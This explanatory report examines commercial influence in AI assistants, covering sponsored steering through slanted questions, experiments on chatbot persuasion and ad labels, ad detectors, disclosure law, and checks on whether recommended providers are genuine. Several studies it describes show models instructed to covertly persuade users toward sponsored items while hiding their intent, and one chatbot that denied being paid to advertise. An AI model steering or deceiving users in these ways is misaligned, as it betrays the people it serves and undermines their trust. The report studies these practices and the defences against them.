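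Omar and colleagues placed the ad inside the prompt, before the question, so they tested what would happen if the separation between ChatGPT's ads and its answering model failed. Their result is a good argument for maintaining that separation. Promotional text might still reach a model in other ways, for instance when a search returns a page that carries a clinic's advertising. It is unclear whether an ad has the same effect there, because the study included only one ad and one question per conversation.

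### Steering by asking the wrong question

An assistant that helps someone choose often asks about their needs first. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether the choice of question could favour a sponsor even if the system making the final recommendation has no information about the sponsor.

One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones with the same battery life and similar prices. Pair A scores 9 out of 10 on one quality (call it sound) and 4 on comfort, while pair B scores 4 on sound and 10 on comfort. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares mostly about sound, a little about comfort and hardly at all about batteries will truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then picks B, although A would have suited them much better. Someone who cares most about comfort gives the same answer and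 gets the right headphones, so no one can tell from the conversation alone which user was badly served.

A clinic could benefit in the same way. If Riverside has early appointments but inexperienced surgeons, asking a patient whether they prefer an early appointment or easy parking will tend to lead to Riverside and give the patient no reason to mention the surgeons' experience.

Li used 40 simulated shopping cases to compare three sets of instructions for the model that asked the question. With neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when Li told the questioning model that the platform would benefit from one product but asked the model to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li explicitly told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's. Compared with the neutral instructions, these explicit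 instructions left the simulated user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

Checking only the final recommendation would not have exposed the problem. Another model reviewed 20 of the conversations in which the assistant had asked slanted questions. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the user had said, although in five of them the user had ended up with a clearly worse product. It did flag, in all 20, that the question had failed to cover the real trade-off between the products. An auditor would therefore need the whole conversation, including the assistant's questions.

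The products were invented from a single template and each simulated user answered only one question, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence about real shoppers. The mild incentive's lack of effect is also a narrow result, but it contrasts usefully with the flight experiment. Li's mild instruction was to stay helpful, with a mention that the platform stood to gain, whereas the booking site's prompt was to favour the sponsors. If that difference explains the results, an operator's system prompts would be a better guide to steering than whether the operator sells ads.

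## Telling the user about a commercial interest

An operator that earns money from referrals can disclose this to its users. Disclosure means telling people about a commercial interest in what they are reading, early and clearly enough for them to take it into account.

Suppose an assistant lists five knee clinics, including Riverside. The operator might disclose that Riverside paid to appear, that the operator earns a commission if the patient books, or how it chose the names, for instance by taking the five best-reviewed of the twelve clinics in its booking scheme. Any of these can be true without the others. A patient told only about the commission would not know that the system never considered twenty-eight of the town's forty clinics.

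### What a label can cover

Labels work best on items that are separate from the answer. The word "Ad" on a card below the answer distinguishes that card from everything else, so a patient who distrusts advertising can skip it. A paid sentence inside the answer is harder to label, though an operator could shade it or put a mark beside it.

If an operator takes money to leave Lakeside out, the answer has no paid entry to label. A general notice that payments affected the list would be honest but hard to use, because the patient couldn't tell whether Riverside would otherwise have come second or twentieth. Paid framing is also hard to label. If an implant maker pays for answers to lead with surgery and Riverside benefits, an "Ad" label on Riverside would be false, since the clinic paid nothing.

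A missing label also affects what people believe. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that its responses contain paid placements. Labelling every paid item would reassure these users only if they trusted the operator to do so.

### An experiment with real book choices

Salvi and colleagues tested a label in a shopping conversation where the choice had consequences. They recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States and asked each to pick one book, to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

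Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and searched the catalogue for them. Each of the chatbot's searches returned five books, and the software randomly marked one of them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

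| Condition | How the system treated sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | Put them at the top of each page, unlabelled | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Showed them first, unlabelled, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, label and warning | Did the same, with a "Sponsored" label and a notice that the chatbot would promote some books | 55.5% | 35.1% |
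| Chat with covert persuasion | Promoted them while hiding the intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be chance. Telling the model to persuade people added another 34.4 points. When the instructions also told it to hide the persuasion, it lost about half its gain over random choice, but hardly anyone noticed they were being persuaded.

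Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. With open persuasion, 22.3% reported bias and their accuracy was 80.1%, which gives a score of 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 17.9%. Most participants did not notice the steering, but those who did could usually say what the chatbot had promoted.

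The 35.1% in the labelled condition probably understates how many people saw the labels. A participant who read "Sponsored" on a book but still thought the chatbot's advice was fair would have reported no bias and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

At the end, participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable differences between conditions, so people the chatbot had persuaded valued their choices about as much as the others did. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search condition, but it fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement condition and by about 5 points in each persuasion condition. With open persuasion, the drop equaled about one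 in seven of those who had kept their book.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The test supports this, but it can't show that the steering was harmless. If a chatbot steered a reader to a book worth $3 to her when she would otherwise have chosen one worth $6, she would still turn down the dollar, and the test wouldn't detect her $3 loss.

### How much the label helped

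The label and warning together lowered sponsored picks by 5.7 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. Chance could plausibly explain it, but the label may still have had an effect. The researchers chose groups of about 400 people to detect differences of roughly 10 points, so they could easily have missed a real effect of 5.

The label's estimated effect on sponsored picks, adjusted for the study's ten comparisons, ranges from a drop of 15.2 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Even the largest drop would leave sponsored picks at 46%, far above the 26.8% for placement alone. The label may have helped moderately, but it is very unlikely to have removed most of the chatbot's influence.

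The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers ran the unlabelled persuasion condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so they did not randomly assign participants to the two. The February study began on the day ChatGPT's first ads appeared, and news of the ads may have changed what participants expected from a chatbot. The labelled condition also combined a label with a warning, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

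A label might do little, partly because of how the models persuaded people. They praised the sponsored books heavily and wrote about 67 more words on each than on the others. But the tactics that best predicted that someone would pick a sponsored book were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. Much of the steering was in the text about books that carried no label. These links between tactics and choices are only associations, because the models chose their tactics as each conversation developed. Labelling did not make the models argue more fairly, and some presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

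None of the persuasion conditions resembles a separate ad card in ChatGPT, where by default the model that writes the answer has no information about which ad appears below it. The closest condition is placement in chat, but the sponsored books there were unlabelled and stood among the chatbot's own recommendations. The labelled persuasion condition is more like the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing, which represent an advertiser. Users at least know which business that is, whereas Salvi's chatbot appeared to be helping people choose among many books.

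### Ads woven into ordinary replies

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its replies. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality and asked them to use it for everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the weaker GPT-3.5, so each combination had about 30 people.

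About half of the people who received the label said they had not noticed it, and only four clicked on it. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the replies look better sourced. People rated GPT-4o replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than those without ads, although the groups were too small to establish this reliably.

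Participants were more inclined to ask the chatbot about the ads than to click the label. About 18 asked, and several told it to stop. One reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, most replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship. An assistant's own account of its sponsors is therefore a poor substitute for a label, which the software that displays the reply can add without relying on the model.

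But a label on the screen is lost when the user copies the text elsewhere. The chatbot wrote a cover letter for one participant, apparently a teacher, and in it praised the design website Canva as a source of classroom materials. An employer reading that letter would see the promotion without the label.

Tang and colleagues had the chatbot advertise in every reply where a product was even slightly relevant, an average of nearly eight times per conversation. A commercial system would probably advertise less often, which would annoy people less but also make the ads harder to spot. Their result applies to one small link in a corner, and a more prominent label might work better.

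*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) advises people to look for disclosure text, sudden changes of tone and little-known brands. The advice about brands makes some sense for calorie-counting apps, because models' training data includes a lot about the famous ones. It works badly for local services, since nearly every knee clinic in a medium-sized town is little known.

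### Disclosing the instructions

A "Sponsored" label discloses a payment but not what the operator told the system to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effect of showing users the instructions alongside a label. In the study, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Some saw no notice, some saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated, and others saw that label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

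The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 with the AI label. Although 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it, it made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Adding the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points and made people judge the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

This effect is much larger than the one Salvi and colleagues found for a label and warning. Seeing the instructions may help people recognise the chatbot's tactics as they read, but the studies differ too much to be sure. For example, one measured political opinions and the other a choice of book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices, and that a notice's truthfulness depends on the company that writes it.

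Other results are less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 participants interacted with a sycophantic AI, one that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Labels warning of this slightly lowered people's trust in the system but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A patient who reads that the operator has a financial interest might likewise feel a little more suspicious but still book the first clinic on the list.

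### Finding unlabelled ads automatically

Software on the user's phone or computer might still detect ads that an operator inserted without labelling. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on answers from AI search services, some with ads inserted by language models. They then tried to evade detection as an advertiser might, using newer models and subtler wording. In the covert style, a product might appear as one reasonable option among several, as a clinic might in a list of five.

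| Detector | Found ads in the original style | Found covert, fact-based ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a language model trained to mark the words that belong to an ad | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, a smaller model that judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, a simple method that looks at which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

A good detector evidently still works when the style changes. Weaker detectors matter because an ad blocker ideally runs on the user's own device, where simple methods are fastest.

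Even the best detector, ModernBERT, would raise many false alarms if hidden ads were rare. It wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 answers without ads, or roughly 0.2%. If one answer in a thousand contained a hidden ad, then among 100,000 answers it would find nearly all of the 100 ads but also flag about 200 answers without ads, so two out of three alarms would be wrong. In the experiment, nearly a third of the answers contained ads, which made the alarms look far more dependable.

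The detectors also respond to promotional writing rather than to payment. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) reports that ordinary answers from Microsoft Copilot and the search service YouChat already contained some advertising-like language, especially where they reused text from a brand's website. A detector may flag an assistant's sentence for repeating Riverside's description of its own "world-class care", even though nobody paid the operator. It would have no promotional sentence to flag if the operator took money to leave Lakeside out. Qiu and Mei similarly note that the evidence on detection covers inserted ad text, not framing, redirection or preference shaping.

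Heineking and colleagues used artificial ads because they knew of no public collection of real ones written into AI answers. That is reassuring about current practice, but it is unclear how well the detectors would work against a company that tested its ads on them first.

### Labels in use

OpenAI originally labeled ChatGPT's ads "Sponsored". By the end of June 2026 it had changed the label to "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). The new label is probably clearer. In its 2015 guidance on ads that resemble articles, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned that readers may take "sponsored by" to mean that a company merely funded the content.

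OpenAI also lets people open a screen that explains why they are seeing an ad. Such a screen can include much more information than a label, such as which parts of the conversation led to the ad. But if people open it as rarely as they clicked the link in Tang's experiment, most will see only the one-word label.

Sponsorship is harder to disclose clearly when paid and unpaid items share a list. Google has tested product displays that mix the two. If a list contains two sponsored clinics and three others, a reader has to check each entry for a label and still can't tell whether the sponsored clinics displaced better ones.

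Websites that earn affiliate commissions usually print a notice that they may receive money when readers buy. An assistant that draws on such a page can repeat its recommendation without the notice. The assistant's operator earns nothing in that case, so it has no commission of its own to disclose. If the operator does earn a commission, a notice beside the booking link would reach users as they decide whether to book, while a sentence on a help page would mostly reach people who were already suspicious.

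### Disclosure law in the United States

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct, and it covers AI products like any others. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choice. Hiding a payment for naming Riverside would very likely be deceptive, because most patients would want to know about it before booking.

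The FTC's Endorsement Guides apply this principle to recommendations. They call for clear disclosure when an endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Mondaq's *FTC Disclosures Still a Focus in Interactive Media* points out that the agency makes no exception for lack of space, and that in 2023 it extended the term "endorser" to virtual influencers (computer-generated characters). An assistant that says "my pick" might also count as an endorser, but this is an inference, because the guides do not name assistants.

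FTC staff also wrote to search companies in 2002 and 2013, telling them to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. In the 2013 letter, they said the same principle would apply to new forms of search, including spoken results. In a 2023 blog post, they applied it to AI, writing that people should know when a response steers them to a provider because of a commercial relationship. Letters, guides and blog posts describe how the agency reads the law, but the FTC would still have to prove deception under Section 5.

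In September 2025, the FTC ordered companies that offer companion chatbots to report on advertising, among other matters, as part of an inquiry that did not accuse them of wrongdoing. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that manipulate their systems' behaviour in ways that contradict consumers' reasonable expectations. Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) gives July 31 as the deadline for comments.

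The FTC's proposed policy statement deals largely with ideological steering. It also argues that a state law conflicts with the FTC Act if it effectively forces AI companies to deceive their customers, and it cites a Colorado law as an example, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). But the reasoning covers commercial steering too. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company's motive is irrelevant, so a profit motive is no excuse. Under the proposal, a company could steer its outputs if it told users clearly and prominently, and more unexpected steering would need a more prominent notice. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Honest mistakes caused by technical limits would not by themselves break the law.

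The most detailed proposal is a bill in the House of Representatives, the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), by Representative Seth Magaziner. Its text is dated August 11, 2026, and it would take effect a year after becoming law, so it could not bind any company before August 2027. It would apply to operators with more than 50,000 monthly users and require disclosure when an answer:

- mentions or recommends a business because of a commercial arrangement;
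- gives general advice that such an arrangement has influenced, including through ranking or omission;
- relies on a system prompt, retrieval source or training data that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement;
- contains an affiliate link or referral code.

The notice would have to name the kind of relationship, appear with or before the content, and stay with the conversation when someone saves or shares it. Operators would also have to keep a register of their commercial arrangements and let users ask whether one had affected a response. They could not instruct a system to deny such a relationship when a user asks directly. An injured person could sue for actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award if the violation was deliberate.

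The bill's main strength is that it covers omissions and system prompts, where ordinary labels fail. However, its wording may be too broad. Read literally, the rule on retrieval sources could require a notice whenever ChatGPT draws on Reddit or another source that OpenAI licenses, even if nobody paid to promote anything. Users would probably stop reading the notice if it appeared on a large share of answers.

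The bill also defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that influences an answer, but the definition doesn't explicitly require the operator to be a party to it. Riverside's payment to a local directory might then count, although the operator has no way of knowing about it. The definition of sponsored content does require an agreement with the operator, but the main disclosure duty doesn't use that term. Congress or the FTC could fix this by limiting the duty to arrangements the operator made.

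### Disclosure law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies that provide search results to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. It also treats hiding a practice's commercial purpose as misleading when that could affect a consumer's decision. A service that lets consumers search for products from different sellers generally has to explain the main factors behind its rankings, which comes close to disclosing how it chose the businesses it lists. The directive exempts online search engines from this duty because a separate 2019 regulation gave them their own.

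The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, according to *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and the threshold is 45 million. Because of the designation, from January 2027 OpenAI must publish a searchable record of its ads that shows who advertised, when each ad ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached.

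Some of the Act's advertising rules cover only online platforms, a different category. Constantin notes that this limit applies to the ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data. The duty to label each ad and name the advertiser is in the same article of the Act, so it has the same limit. Consumer law still prohibits OpenAI from hiding advertising, but a regulator would have to rely on those more general rules.

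The EU's AI Act adds little on this point. Since August 2, 2026, it has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. That kind of notice doesn't disclose who pays, and it made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the earlier rules on unfair trading in April 2025. It bans editorial content that promotes a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. More generally, a business misleads consumers if it hides its commercial intent and this could change their decisions. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover without going to court first.

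Here is how the rules would probably apply to three kinds of referral income.

| Rules | Labelled ad card below the answer | Commission if the patient books a clinic that paid nothing to be named | Paid phrase inside the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act and guidance | Lawful if people readily recognise it as an ad | Operator should probably disclose it next to the recommendation | Likely deceptive without a clear, prominent notice |
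| EU: consumer law | Lawful if the label is clear | Operator must disclose it if it improves the clinic's ranking; otherwise arguable | Unlawful if undisclosed, most clearly where the answer counts as search results |
| UK: 2024 Act | Lawful if the label is clear | Hiding it could be a misleading omission | Unlawful if undisclosed, at least where it could affect the patient's decision |
| US House bill, if enacted | Needs a label if the card counts as part of the response | Needs a notice if the answer contains an affiliate link or the commission influenced it | Needs a notice and can't pass as the AI's own reasoning |

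The commission is the least certain case. An operator could argue that it chose the clinic on merit and that the later payment changed nothing. A patient might still reasonably want to know that the operator earns money from one clinic but not another. In medicine, law and finance, separate bans on referral fees may make the commission unlawful even if the operator fully discloses it.

### Whether disclosure is enough

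The best argument for relying on disclosure is that adults often get advice from people with a financial stake in it. A customer knows that a car salesman wants to sell a car and takes that into account. Users who know that a business paid for a referral can likewise decide how much that matters to them. Advertising also pays for assistants that many people use for free, and it lets a new clinic reach patients when the model has no information about it.

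The argument holds for ad cards but is weaker for the answer itself, because people can't correct for a payment's effect on the result without some idea of how large it was. The car buyer can visit another dealer and compare, but a patient who learns that sponsors influenced a list of clinics would have to repeat the search elsewhere to find out how they changed it, which defeats the purpose of asking an assistant.

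Disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who could see it better. The advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised discounted the advice too little to make up for it. The company that instructs a language model has income to protect, even though the model does not, and it might treat a notice as permission to steer users harder.

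Keeping sponsors out of the answer looks more effective than labelling them. In Salvi's first study, people picked sponsored books 34.4 points less often when their chatbot wasn't instructed to persuade them than when it was. The label and warning lowered sponsored picks by 5.7 points. The experiment involved only books, and the labelled group came from a separate study, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. Putting sponsored content in a separate card also makes labels more useful, because readers can see what the label covers more easily than in a slanted paragraph.

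Separation can't deal with commissions in the same way, because the operator earns from the answer itself. The operator could withhold commission rates from the model and include clinics that pay no commission, but it would still profit whenever a patient chose a clinic that pays one. Where such commissions are legal, the best remedy is probably a notice beside the booking link that discloses the commission and explains how the clinics were chosen.

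There is a strong case for banning paid phrases and paid omissions. Under a ban, a regulator with access to a company's contracts would only need to check whether anybody had paid to influence the answers, not judge whether a notice was prominent enough. A ban would be no easier to police from the outside than a duty to label, since payments could be kept secret under either rule. It would disrupt little at first, as no major operator documents selling such influence. However, it could push some of the money into web pages written for the models to read, which would remain legal and be even harder to trace.

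Disclosure to people other than the user may prove more valuable than another on-screen label. Once OpenAI's European ad record opens, researchers could see when a hotel or shop began advertising and check whether ChatGPT's answers named it more often afterwards. This comparison would be weaker evidence than switching a campaign on and off at random, and researchers would learn little from it about clinics, because OpenAI generally doesn't accept medical advertisers outside the United States.

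## Checking that a provider is real, licensed and suitable

An operator needs to vet providers even if it refuses all payment for referrals and explains exactly how it picks names, because it can still send a patient to a clinic that closed last year. Vetting means checking that a provider exists and can be reached at the details given, is who it claims to be, holds any licence the work requires, and suits the user. These four checks are separate because a provider can pass any one of them and fail the next.

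| Check | What it asks about Riverside Knee Clinic | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and contact details | Is the clinic open, and does the phone number work? | It moved in the spring, and the old number is dead |
| Identity | Does the number or website belong to Riverside? | The number works, but an impostor answers |
| Licence or standing | May its staff do this work? | The clinic is genuine, but its surgeon's licence has lapsed |
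| Fit | Does it suit this patient? | The surgeon is licensed, but the clinic doesn't take the patient's insurance |

Assistants have failed even to establish that a provider is real. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. That figure is the worst result, not the usual one, but checking that the company existed should have prevented all of these recommendations.

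A working online shop can still be fraudulent, as the case of the British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley shows. The company went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has an official website. Futurism reports that when the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for the brand's popular bags, ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the old site. The copies loaded and took orders, but according to TechSpot they delivered nothing and stole buyers' payment details.

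An AI answer can also name a real provider but get their background wrong. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*, a review, describes a 2023 study in which a model gave incorrect information about a surgeon's CV. A patient who relied on it would reach the right surgeon but be misinformed about their training.

Asking the assistant to confirm its own answer helps only if the system then looks something up, because a model can produce a confirmation as easily as it produces a name. Willison (2024) recounts the case of a man who found a supposed Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta AI whether it was genuine. Meta AI replied that it was, and the man was caught in a scam.

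### Fake shops in shopping answers

Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, ran the largest recent test of the identity check. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock, and collected 6,795 answers. The questions included which websites are best for buying a brand and whether it ships internationally (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

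Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site (0.09 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05).

The headline rates count every appearance of a risky site, even when the answer includes a warning. This matters most for ChatGPT, which gave a warning in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If the answers with warnings are not counted, its rate falls from 8% to about 6%.

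Podqi's "risky" category is also broad. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), it includes shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address harms nobody until a fraudster buys it, but the assistant may still be recommending it by then. Podqi sells protection against these problems, so it benefits from a wide definition.

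The assistants pointed to risky sites in 16% of answers to questions about international shipping and regional websites, and they sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. Podqi tested only shopping questions, but a patient who asks whether a small chain of clinics has a branch in the next town is asking something similar.

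The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first of Podqi's two test rounds to 7% in the second. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop. The companies may have improved their systems, or some of the sites may have gone offline. The questions were prepared in advance, so the results don't show how many real shoppers clicked on a bad link or lost money.

Even a good warning protects only a person who reads it, so agents that buy for the user have to recognise fraud themselves. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models went shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one.

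### Wrong phone numbers and login pages

A user who asks for a bank's login page has already chosen the bank, so the assistant only has to get the address right. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test in which researchers asked GPT-4.1 family models where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

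The brands did not control 34% of the domains, but this figure counts each domain once, however often it came up, so it doesn't mean that a third of users would have gone to the wrong place. Most of the wrong domains were empty. The danger was that a criminal could register one and wait for the model to send people there.

A follow-up in June 2026 looked for sites that criminals already controlled. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* covers 2,905 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the answers and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo.

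The two results can't show whether assistants have become safer, because 34% is a share of distinct domains and 1.7% is a share of answers. They suggest the source of the error has changed. The 2025 models mostly made up addresses, whereas the 2026 systems search the web and pick up pages planted by criminals. Netcraft, which sells services to detect and remove such pages, also found in 2025 that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global banks, which fits Podqi's result for small brands.

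A phone number is harder for a user to judge than a web address, which at least contains a name. In 2025, Alex Rivlin called a number that Google's AI Overviews gave for the cruise company Royal Caribbean's customer service. An impostor answered, took Rivlin's credit card details and ran up $768 in charges, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*. Rivlin had first looked for the number in the company's app and not found it, according to the Washington Post report that the database reproduces.

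TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that the same false number also appeared in Google and ChatGPT answers as the customer service line for Disney and Princess cruises. A simple program could have caught this by flagging any number listed for several competing companies, though it would raise some false alarms because some companies share call centres. Google removed the examples that reporters sent it. OpenAI said that some pages with the false number had gone offline but that its systems could take time to reflect this.

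How often AI models give wrong phone numbers is less certain. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports that, across 178 questions, 64% of the numbers from seven models matched the brand's own customer service page. The marketing agency also calls ChatGPT the least accurate model at 68%, which can't be right if the figures have the same basis, because 68% is above the overall rate. A number that doesn't match the page may still reach another department at the company. The more useful finding is that 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, where numbers can be old or fraudulent.

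### Real surgeons, misleading certificates

Assistants do much better at naming doctors than the fake shops would suggest. In March 2026, Gupta, Bhagwat and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity for five board-certified plastic surgeons in each of the 50 US states (*Identification of Board-Certified Plastic Surgeons Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Board-certified doctors have completed their specialty's training and passed its examinations. The researchers looked up all 1,000 names online and in the certifying board's records.

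| Check | Share of the 1,000 names that passed |
|---|---|
| The person exists | 100% |
| The person is a plastic surgeon | 94.1% |
| The person is a plastic surgeon certified by the American Board of Plastic Surgery | 92.5% |

Gemini was right for 98.0% of its names, Claude for 91.6%, ChatGPT for 90.4% and Perplexity for 90.0%. But a patient usually gets a list. If each of five names has a 92.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.925⁵ ≈ 0.68, so about a third of lists would include someone who didn't meet the patient's one stated requirement. The share would be lower if the errors cluster in a few states.

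Some of these errors are mild. Nearly two-thirds of the doctors who weren't plastic surgeons were ear, nose and throat specialists, and almost all of those were certified in facial plastic surgery, so they may be a good choice for someone who wants a nose operation. A group of twelve doctors is more worrying because they had ties to the American Board of Cosmetic Surgery, whose certification does not require equally rigorous surgical training, and eleven of them were general surgeons. A doctor in this group can truthfully write "board-certified" on a website. If a model repeats the phrase without checking which board issued the certificate, it will mislead the patient even though the statement is true.

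The request included the words "board-certified", and Gupta and colleagues note that less specific requests could give very different results. Asking for five names per state is also an easy test, since a model can fill the list with well-known surgeons. The audit did not cover whether the surgeons' phone numbers worked, whether they took new patients or whether a medical board had disciplined them. There seem to be no comparable audits of the lawyers and therapists that models name.

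Fit is harder to audit because it depends on the patient. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, studied it indirectly by testing what makes a model pick one doctor over another. They wrote profiles of invented family doctors, all certified and nearby, and varied the other details at random. Each model saw five profiles and had to recommend one doctor to a patient, so if a detail made no difference, doctors with that detail would be picked about 20% of the time.

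Ratings and fees mattered most. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20.0 points. At that rate, the higher rating would offset a fee increase of about $157 per visit. Patients would look at roughly the same things, although ratings often reflect friendliness and waiting times more than medical skill.

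The models also responded to details that should be irrelevant. Being listed first was worth $11, and a name that suggested a woman added 2.5 points. Names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor added 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with names that suggested a white doctor. The models had to explain each choice, but at most 0.03% of their explanations mentioned gender or ethnicity. Six of the seven models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer and the seventh was GPT-4o mini, so these effects may be larger or smaller in today's leading assistants.

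### Crisis lines

To refer someone who is thinking about suicide, an assistant needs only a few correct hotline numbers for each country. Early systems often gave none. *The Goldilocks Zone*, published in January 2025, reports that five AI tools encouraged users to seek help in 79% of answers to suicide-related queries but included a hotline number in only 24%. Gemini gave a number for 29 of the 30 queries, while the three versions of ChatGPT never gave one. Later that year, Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT always encouraged people to get help but gave specific resources much less often.

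Some referrals also came late. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, three of seven chatbots gave a specific number in a simulated crisis, but two of the three did not do so until two messages after the user had mentioned suicidal thoughts.

The leading assistants have since improved. In December 2025, a London reporter for The Verge told several chatbots about thoughts of self-harm. ChatGPT and Gemini promptly listed the right British services, and gave suitable numbers for other countries when the reporter appeared to be connecting from them. The companion app Replika at first ignored the message and talked about its own name. This was one person's test, but the reporter checked the numbers as well as whether the assistants gave any.

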